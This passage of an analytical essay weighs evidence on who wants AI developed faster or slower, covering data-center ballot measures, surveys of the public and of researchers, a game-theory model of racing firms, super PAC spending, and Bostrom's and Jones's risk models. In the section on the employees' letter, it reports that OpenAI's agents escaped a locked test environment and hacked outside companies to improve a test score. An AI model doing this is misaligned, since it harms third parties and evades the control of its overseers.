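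Some evidence suggests that the issue shifted a small share of votes. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo (2026) polled 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centers favoured the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 to 25 percent. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and people who already disliked the president may have adopted their view of data centers from his opponents. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on Trump and the economy, and that calling it a data-center election was wishful thinking.

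### Votes on data centers

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers that day, by Mills's count. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

Counts of data-center measures differ. Engadget counted 45 on the morning after the vote, when five places had not yet posted results, and Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) counted nearly 40. Counting them is difficult partly because it requires deciding what qualifies as a data-center measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker, covers measures whose question is itself about data centers, including advisory questions and voter-approval rules that campaigners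 wrote to stop a particular project. Applying that rule to a measure on industrial projects in general would take judgement.

The margins were large. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) gives unofficial results for Perry, Trenton and Sunbury, and Engadget gives them for Hubbard and Urbana. Two earlier votes in 2026 went the same way. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) covers the vote on a ban in Monterey Park, California, and Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) covers the April vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, on a type of tax financing that data centers use.

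| Place | Measure | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Restrictions | 87% |
| Monterey Park, California | Ban | 86% |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | 80% |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban on large facilities | 79% |
| Hubbard, Ohio | Ban | 77% |
| Urbana, Ohio | Ban | 76% |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voter approval for tax districts over $10 million | 66% |

The results of these votes were apparently not much more hostile than national opinion, even though many of the places that hold them have a proposed project nearby and residents who have organised against it. Mother Jones reports that 77 percent of all voters in the November measures rejected data center development, almost the same as the 76 percent of voters nationally who told NBC they would oppose a data center in their community. Annenberg's lower figure of 61 percent comes from a question with a neutral option, which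 a quarter of respondents chose. Among those who picked a side, 81 percent were opposed.

A margin of 87 to 13 shows that a view is widespread, but not that anyone holds it strongly. Getting a measure onto the ballot is better evidence of strong feeling, because somebody has to draft it and collect signatures. Mother Jones reports that citizens started more than half of the November measures. Residents don't seem to have formed a comparable movement to demand data centers. Governing reports that the ban in Monterey Park faced no formal opposition campaign, and that the developer had already withdrawn. But the industry can push for what it wants in other ways, including campaign spending.

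A local vote against a data center also involves a sacrifice, which answering an opinion poll doesn't. WVXU reports that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce expects data centers to bring the state $40 billion of investment through 2030, along with jobs and tax revenue. If a town voted down a project that promised to cut every household's taxes by $300 a year, and voters believed the promise, the median voter would have shown that avoiding the project was worth at least $300 a year to them. Such estimates would be more reliable than survey answers, but they would measure how much people would pay to avoid a nearby data center, not how much they would pay to slow the pace of AI.

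### From data centers to pace

The difference matters because people dislike data centers for many reasons unrelated to how soon AI arrives. Ohio voters told WVXU's reporter that they objected to electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects. When people explained their opposition in their own words in the August survey in Talking Points Memo, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent said they distrusted AI or the AI industry. That is between 8 and 13 percent of all adults, depending on whether the researchers calculated the percentages from opponents only. It is probably an underestimate, since people tend to give the first reason that comes to mind, and someone who wrote about water may also distrust AI.

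Annenberg's two surveys give stronger evidence that attitudes toward AI and toward data centers are separate. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between March and summer, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the difference. A worsening view of AI therefore doesn't explain the rise in opposition to data centers. Frequent AI users also viewed the two differently. They split evenly on AI's impact, 29 percent positive and 29 percent negative, but opposed data centers in their area by 60 to 17 percent.

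Views on data centers are still somewhat connected to views on AI. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centers in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. In focus groups that Cygnal's founder described to Mills' *Newsweek* colleagues, some people asked why anyone needed more data centers when the services they already used worked well, which is close to saying that AI can wait. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, said at the same event that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing.

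In 2023, before data centers became a common election issue, the AIMS survey included a question about a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Support averaged 4.64 out of 7, slightly below support for slowing AI by regulation. People who backed slowing AI also tended to back a set of bans that included this one, with a correlation of 0.64. So many Americans will accept limits on data centers to limit AI, at least when a question explicitly links the two, which the local measures didn't do.

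The measures may also do little to slow AI. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that many of them apply only above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. WVXU reports that most projects already under construction in Ohio will go ahead. A company that can't build in one town can look for another, so a resident can want AI to arrive quickly and vote against a local data center without contradiction. If enough places refused, new computing capacity would become scarcer and the pace might slow, but voters in a single town have no reason to think their decision will have that effect.

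Opposition to data centers is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people want AI to slow down. Since 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too fast and 61 percent oppose local data centers, at least 25 percent must hold both views, and the CBS News finding suggests that the true share is larger. But someone who holds both views may care strongly about water and be only mildly uneasy about the pace of AI.

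### What the intense cautious voters fear

Strongly cautious people are not necessarily the fearful minority if many of them worry about bills, jobs or children. The best evidence on this is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages about the risks of AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, so each message came up about three times per person, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

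Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This complicates the result, since an attack with such weapons could be the kind of catastrophe that p(doom) covers. People may respond better to a catastrophe they can picture than to the idea of extinction.

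The AIMS survey had a similar pattern two years earlier. Agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction averaged 3.86, just below neutral, while agreement that AI may harm future generations averaged 5.07. The statements also differ in wording, and "likely" is harder to agree with than "may". Still, average support for slowing AI was well above neutral even though average agreement about extinction was not, so most of that support can't have depended on a firm belief that AI will kill everyone.

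The message test has weaknesses. Trippenbach and several of his co-authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and public opinion, and they wanted to find messages that would mobilise people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and other wordings might have done better for existential risk too. People who choose a message as compelling also won't necessarily act on it. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

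A more basic limitation is that the test measured what moves the average respondent. If 5 percent of people found extinction more compelling than everything else and the other 95 percent ranked it last, it would still come last, or close to it, in the overall results. The test is therefore good evidence that most cautious people are not mainly afraid of extinction, but it can't rule out a fearful minority or show that its members care less than others do. Forced choices don't record how large each person's stakes are, and a few very large stakes could pull an average away from the median.

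People who fear for their jobs can also have a large stake in the pace of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found in spring that 41 percent of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. If a worker would earn $20,000 a year less after losing their job to AI, and puts the chance of that at one in four, a year's delay would be worth about $5,000 to them. That is as much as each of the five fearful people would pay in the earlier example of 100 people. The worker could value the delay that much without believing that AI threatens anyone's life, so a poll question about extinction would not identify them. Someone who voted to ban data centers because of the noise might pay just as much to keep one away, but nothing to delay AI by a year.

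## Do investors and developers want AI to go faster?

Investors and AI developers don't all want faster AI, though they are the obvious people to want it strongly, since early AI could make many of them rich. AI researchers are split almost evenly between wanting a faster pace and wanting a slower one. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for ways to slow the field down, and AI money paid for both sides of the fight over regulation in the 2026 midterms. Much of the spending on faster AI also comes from a wish to get there first, which a company can have without wanting AI as a whole to arrive sooner.

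### Beating a rival

Suppose two firms, A and B, are on course to reach some capability at the same time and split a market worth $100 billion. Either firm can spend an extra $20 billion to get there a year sooner. If only one does, it gets $80 billion of the market and the other gets $20 billion. Arriving a year sooner also earns a firm $5 billion from earlier profits. But rushing makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt the whole industry, so each firm that speeds up adds $4 billion to the expected losses of both.

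| | B keeps its pace | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its pace | A $50bn, B $50bn | A $16bn, B $61bn |
| A speeds up | A $61bn, B $16bn | A $27bn, B $27bn |

If A speeds up alone, it gets $80 billion plus $5 billion, minus the $20 billion it spent and $4 billion of expected losses, which leaves $61 billion. Each firm is $11 billion better off speeding up, whatever the other does. So both speed up, and each ends with $27 billion instead of the $50 billion it would have had if neither had sped up. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

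Firm A would spend up to $31 billion to speed itself up. But if both firms could arrive a year sooner for free, A would gain $5 billion from earlier profits and lose $8 billion from the extra risk. Its willingness to pay for AI as a whole to arrive a year sooner is therefore minus $3 billion. The two firms spend $40 billion between them to go faster, even though both would prefer AI not to arrive sooner. An agreement to keep to the slower pace would be worth $23 billion to each firm, $20 billion of it in saved spending. A promise wouldn't be enough to hold them to it, because a firm would gain $11 billion by breaking the agreement.

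The firms might want AI sooner if the numbers were different. If earlier profits were worth $12 billion to each firm instead of $5 billion, each would gain $4 billion from a common speed-up. They would still race, and they would still be better off if they agreed not to. So how much companies spend on racing is poor evidence of whether they want the whole field to go faster.

Whether investors want AI to go faster depends on what they own. Someone who owns shares only in A wants A to speed up. Someone with equal stakes in both firms wants neither to speed up, because the firms' combined value falls from $100 billion to $77 billion if one does and to $54 billion if both do. A company that sells chips to both could take in much of the $40 billion they spend, so its shareholders gain from the race whichever firm wins.

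Governments, like the firms, can be unwilling to slow down while a rival keeps going. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". That is a reason not to slow down alone, but he might still want both countries to go slower.

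### What pace researchers prefer

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. It tells them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally", so a faster pace wouldn't help anyone beat a rival. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers from October 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results of a repeat survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026.

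| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 34%, including "much faster" |
| Much faster | 15.6% | Counted above |

The median researcher preferred the current speed in both 2023 and 2024. In 2023, slightly more researchers wanted a faster pace (38 percent) than a slower one (35 percent), and those who wanted it much faster outnumbered those who wanted it much slower by three to one. On a scale from minus 2 (much slower) to plus 2 (much faster), the average answer that year was 0.14, a little above the median of zero. By the end of 2024, as many researchers wanted a slower pace as a faster one, and the share who wanted it much slower had almost doubled. Researchers still favor speed much more than the American public does.

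Researchers who are optimistic about AI don't necessarily want it sooner. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought that human-level AI was more likely to have good long-run effects than bad ones, but only 38 percent wanted faster progress. So at least about 30 percent of researchers were optimistic but didn't want faster progress.

These answers probably understate how much researchers would personally pay for speed. The question is about what would be good for humanity, so it leaves out salaries, shares and reputations. A researcher with millions of dollars in company stock could sincerely answer "slower" and still have a lot to gain from a faster pace. The survey also likely misses the people with the most money at stake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples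 from. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10 percent in 2024.

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 118 AI experts and 396 registered US voters whether the risks of advanced AI should be met by accelerating progress, maintaining it, slowing it down or pausing it indefinitely (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Experts were more likely than voters to choose accelerating or maintaining progress, and less likely to choose slowing or pausing it. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (a chi-square statistic of 56.04 with three degrees of freedom). Its size is roughly 0.33 on a scale where 0 means the two groups gave identical answers and 1 means they shared no answers, which is a moderate difference with a lot of overlap.

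The wording presents pace as a way of dealing with risk, which may have made both groups more cautious. Besides differing in expertise, the experts came from all over the world and had an average age of 32, while the voters were all American and averaged 44. Only 120 of the 8,000 experts the team emailed agreed to take part, and people with strong views in either direction may have been more willing to answer. Fewer experts than voters wanted the companies developing AI to manage most of its risks (about 15 percent compared with about 26 percent), which doesn't fit the idea of an industry bloc.

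Neither survey separates people who work for companies from people who work at universities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did this for 111 AI professionals and asked them when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They could answer never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided. Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development, which must mean 36 percent, since only 16 percent of respondents worked in industry. Field's shares for each occupation match a total of 86 people, 14 of them from industry, so the 36 percent is probably five people.

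Fourteen people are too few to represent an industry, but they agreed slightly more than academics did that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, with an average of 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. They also rejected more firmly than any other group the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Across the whole sample, people who wanted AGI soon tended to think that humans could always switch off an AI that behaved badly (3.4 out of 5), and people who never wanted it built tended not to (1.8). So a researcher's beliefs about AI may matter as much for their preferred pace as who employs them. The sample is a weak basis for comparing the two, though, because most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

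Researchers are much more united against a complete halt. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 percent of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Some of the third who want slower progress must also reject a pause, unless the two surveys reached very different people. The most recent figure comes from a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. With so few respondents, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so the survey doesn't show that opinion has moved since 2024, even after the alarming incidents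 of the summer.

### The employees' letter and the executives' statements

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all of them at companies building the most advanced models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher count the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs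 Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for mechanisms that could coordinate a slowdown later, not for a change of pace now, so someone who wants AI as soon as possible could sign it. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agree. But the letter shows that many people who build AI think competition could push the pace beyond what they would choose together, as in the example of the two firms.

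Their employers soon said similar things. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself. In early September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads part of Anthropic's safety research, publicly agreed that the danger was real. On September 12 Amodei called for slower development and for independent outsiders to evaluate AI models. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that Altman had already told his staff he was open to slowing OpenAI down. SMARTmania's *Šance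 na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he agreed with Amodei's call.

But a company gives up little by calling for a joint slowdown. In the example, a firm that intends to keep racing gains $34 billion if it can talk its rival into holding back. A firm that is ahead also has reason to want everyone to stop where they are. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who has pushed for AI regulation, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, Axios reports. Actions that require a company to give something up are more convincing. OpenAI paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face attack, although a company that has just lost control of its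 agents may have little choice.

SMARTmania reports a different objection from Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He thinks the companies could stop on their own and exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem. Whether he is right depends on how much danger a firm adds by speeding up. In the example, A gains $15 billion from speeding up, before subtracting what the added risk costs it. If that risk costs A $4 billion, A races. If it costs more than $15 billion, A does better to hold back whatever B does, and there is no dilemma. An executive who puts a high probability on catastrophe can still think the added risk is small if they believe a rival would build the same system a few months later anyway. Without that belief, it is hard to see why someone who fears extinction as much as some of these people say they do would need a rival's agreement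 before slowing down.

### Money in the midterms

The companies and their investors also spent money on the midterm elections, mostly through two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Public First, supported candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI, while the other, Leading the Future, supported candidates it expected to favour light federal rules. The table combines a post-election report carried by NDTV Profit with figures that Scripps News published during the campaign.

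| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, other advocates of AI safety | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman |
| Raised by the time of Scripps News' report | $80 million | $125 million |
| Spent | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

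Which of the two networks looks richer depends on the measure. Leading the Future had raised over 50% more than Public First, and it had announced $140 million in commitments early in the campaign. But it spent less than half of what it raised, while Public First spent nearly four-fifths. The spending totals are also inexact, because Public First supplied its own figure and the figure for Leading the Future is a minimum. Both networks work through several committees, so counting only the main one gives a lower total. For instance, the $8 million spent against Bores came from a committee called Think Big, which gets most of its money from Leading the Future.

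Leading the Future's better record of wins is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly taken a position on AI. Two of its races were still undecided when the report came out. It also lost some expensive races, including one where it spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written one of the country's most far-reaching state laws on AI.

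The most expensive contest described in either report was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, was running for Congress, and the two networks together spent $23 million on the race. He lost, even though Public First spent almost twice as much as its opponents. The defeat rallied supporters of AI safety and divided OpenAI. Brockman, the company's president, had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew the second donation after massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

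### What the near-balance shows

The two networks spent about $117 million in total, 54 percent of it in favour of stricter rules. The candidates were arguing about regulation, not pace, so this spending doesn't measure how much donors would pay for faster or slower AI. A donor who wants AI soon may support outside audits to prevent an accident that would halt development. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, funded largely by the technology industry. Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems, supplied half of the money that Public First had raised. It may also have a commercial reason to support strict rules, if it already does much of what they would require and its rivals don't.

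The candidates didn't split clearly into faster and slower camps either. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the biggest beneficiaries of Leading the Future, said he wanted federal guardrails so that AI develops carefully. The network also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who later supported state regulation that its donors opposed.

So few donors gave the money that one donor's decision could have changed which side spent more. Public First outspent Leading the Future by about $9 million. If Brockman had made his second donation and the network had spent it, Leading the Future would have been ahead by $16 million. Without Anthropic's half, Public First would have raised only $40 million and couldn't have matched its opponents. The totals therefore show what a handful of rich people and companies wanted, but they are almost no evidence of what investors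 or developers in general want.

A donation also doesn't directly measure how much the donor cares, because its size depends partly on how much the donor thinks it will achieve. Someone who gives $25 million to make light regulation one percentage point more likely must value light regulation at $2.5 billion or more. If they expected the money to make a difference of ten points, valuing it at $250 million would be enough to justify the donation. Much of that value could come from an advantage over rivals, as in the two-firm example. The AI donors also spent less than some others did. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, more than both AI networks combined, and Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the elections as a whole.

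A dollar spent on blocking AI rules may also go further than a dollar spent on passing them. A new federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so opponents of regulation need to win at only one stage, while supporters need to win at all of them. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

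Campaign money also leaves out most of what ordinary people would pay. One large investor may find it worthwhile to donate alone, but a voter mildly worried about AI has no reason to think a small gift will change anything. If AP-NORC's September figure is right, about 170 million American adults think AI is developing too fast. Public First spent about 37 cents for each of them. If they had each given a dollar to slow AI down, they would have outspent both networks combined.

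## Do the gravely ill and people who hope for longer lives want AI faster?

Gravely ill people have more to lose from a delay in AI than investors do, because they may die before a cure arrives. If people considered only their own interests, those close to death should accept the most risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for speed. The polls provide little evidence that they do. In most of them, Americans over 65 are at least as likely as younger adults to say that AI is developing too fast. But age is only a rough measure of closeness to death, and these polls don't report the views of gravely ill people separately.

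### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building AI to risky surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up to death within months. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. People who want AI stopped sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette, a game that a healthy person can decline to play. Bostrom thinks everyone is in the heart patient's position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

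The argument attracted attention partly because Bostrom, a philosopher, had spent decades warning that AI could cause human extinction. He still thinks it could, but in this paper he takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years if *x* is below 97 percent.

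The 97 percent figure depends on the assumption of 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if the quality of life also doubled. For a patient with two years left who would gain 20 more, the highest acceptable risk would be 91 percent, even with no improvement in the quality of life.

These figures also assume that every extra year is equally valuable. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he makes each further year worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. This lowers the acceptable risk from 50 to 40 percent for a gamble that doubles remaining life, but only from 97 to 93 percent for the choice between now and never, where the potential gain is enormous. It is hard to know whether people value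 their thousandth year nearly as much as this rate implies.

### How long to wait

Another option is to wait until AI is safer. Bostrom lets *m*₀ be the yearly rate of death before superintelligence, *m*₁ the much lower rate after a successful launch, *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Expected remaining life is longest if the launch comes after

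*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if that number is zero or negative. This amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Beyond that point, people lose more from dying while they wait than they gain from further safety work.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with 40 years left should want the launch when the risk reaches 19 percent, which takes about nine years. If safety research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be about four years. If it reduced the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best choice under the formula would be to launch immediately, because waiting would barely lower the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is very high can therefore still want AI sooner if they also think delay is useless.

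Bostrom calculates these dates for the whole population, but he notes that the best date differs from person to person. Applying his formula to people with different life expectancies shows how much it differs, again assuming that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Expected years left without AI | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |
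| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 2 | 82% | None |

The young adult in the first row and the patient in the last hold the same views on how dangerous AI is and how fast it is becoming safer. But their preferred launch dates are more than a decade apart, because the patient will probably not live to see safer AI.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is usually a short delay rather than full speed throughout. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. So he suggests reaching that capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who accepted this would want the capability to arrive sooner but its wide release to be delayed.

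The case for speed weakens if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry the same risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does today. Somebody who hopes for a much longer life might therefore want faster medical research, including narrow medical AI, but slower progress toward superintelligence. This person might well tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

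### Priority for the worse off

Many ethicists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours launching AI earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, and the old and the sick are less able to wait. He also warns that the people who decide when to launch may always come from the healthy middle of the population. Each generation of them would have its own reasons to wait a few decades, and the launch might never happen.

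Old people are worse off than the young if we count the years a person has left, but better off if we count the years a person has already enjoyed, in which case the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years.

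The best date would also be much later if a life were complete at around 70 and further years added little. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth extending because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

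That study supports his view that old people value living longer, but it is evidence against his suggestion that people in poor health have little to lose. Most of these patients rated a year in their current health as worth at least 11 months in excellent health. The people choosing on their behalf underestimated how much the patients valued that time. Healthy people who imagine that a very sick person would take any risk may be making the same mistake.

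### Children and consent

Bostrom's paper shocked the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts people's wellbeing and largely ignores their other preferences. He cares about future generations, which the person-affecting perspective leaves out. At 58, he also fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. He suspects that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of extinction they would accept in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 percent.

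Caring about other people can greatly change how much risk a person would accept. The patient with two years left who would gain 20 more would accept a 91 percent risk if she thought only of herself. If her grandchildren's survival matters as much to her as another 100 years of her own life, her limit drops to 16 percent, because she is now risking the equivalent of 102 years of her life to gain 20. Her limit would rise again if the same AI also gave her grandchildren longer lives, but they could probably get that benefit from a later, safer launch.

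Bostrom accepts that an old person might want delay for a grandchild's sake, but says young people love their parents and grandparents too, so the two effects might roughly cancel out across the population. They may cancel out when choosing the best date for everyone alive, but a dying patient who worries about a grandchild would still be less eager for speed. The argument also leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue after them. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences need not match what is best for them according to his models, and he lists concern for relatives and future generations among the possible reasons.

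Häggström's other main objection is about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes that building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Americans, at least, don't seem close to giving that consent, since 64 percent say that AI is developing too fast.

A supporter of speed could reply that the sick never consented to delay either. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 62 million would die during a year's delay, and AI might have prevented some of those deaths. The two sides disagree about which choice needs permission. Häggström thinks it is the one that could kill everybody, including people who would have been content with an ordinary lifespan. In the surgery comparison, the patient who might die also decides whether to have the operation. With AI, either the sick or the healthy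 would be deciding for the other group as well.

### Extra money and extra years

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compared the risk of extinction with a different benefit, economic growth. In his basic model, each year of running AI makes people 10 percent richer but brings a 1 percent chance of ending the world. Jones emphasises that he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

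The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Running AI for another year at a 1 percent risk therefore brings an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 percent, so it is worth doing. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

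How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk were 2 percent a year, the loss from the first year alone would be 12 percent, more than the gain, and people at all three levels of risk aversion would refuse to run AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a model in which the risk builds up gradually, and similarly concludes that when risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

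Longer lives change this result because extra years lose value more slowly than extra money. A person can spend only so much in a day, but a longer life gives them more days. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones says that if AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. By comparison, someone who wanted only to maximise their expected years would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for a doubled lifespan.

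Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the case for taking large risks depends mainly on medicine. A patient with a year to live has almost nothing to gain from 10 percent growth, so their choice is nearly all about survival. A healthy person who lives comfortably and doubts that AI will cure ageing should be close to the cautious rows of the table. Both authors also expect poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because the poor have more to gain. The polls don't obviously support this. YouGov found in May that 56 percent of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47 percent of those with higher incomes.

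### Paying for survival near death

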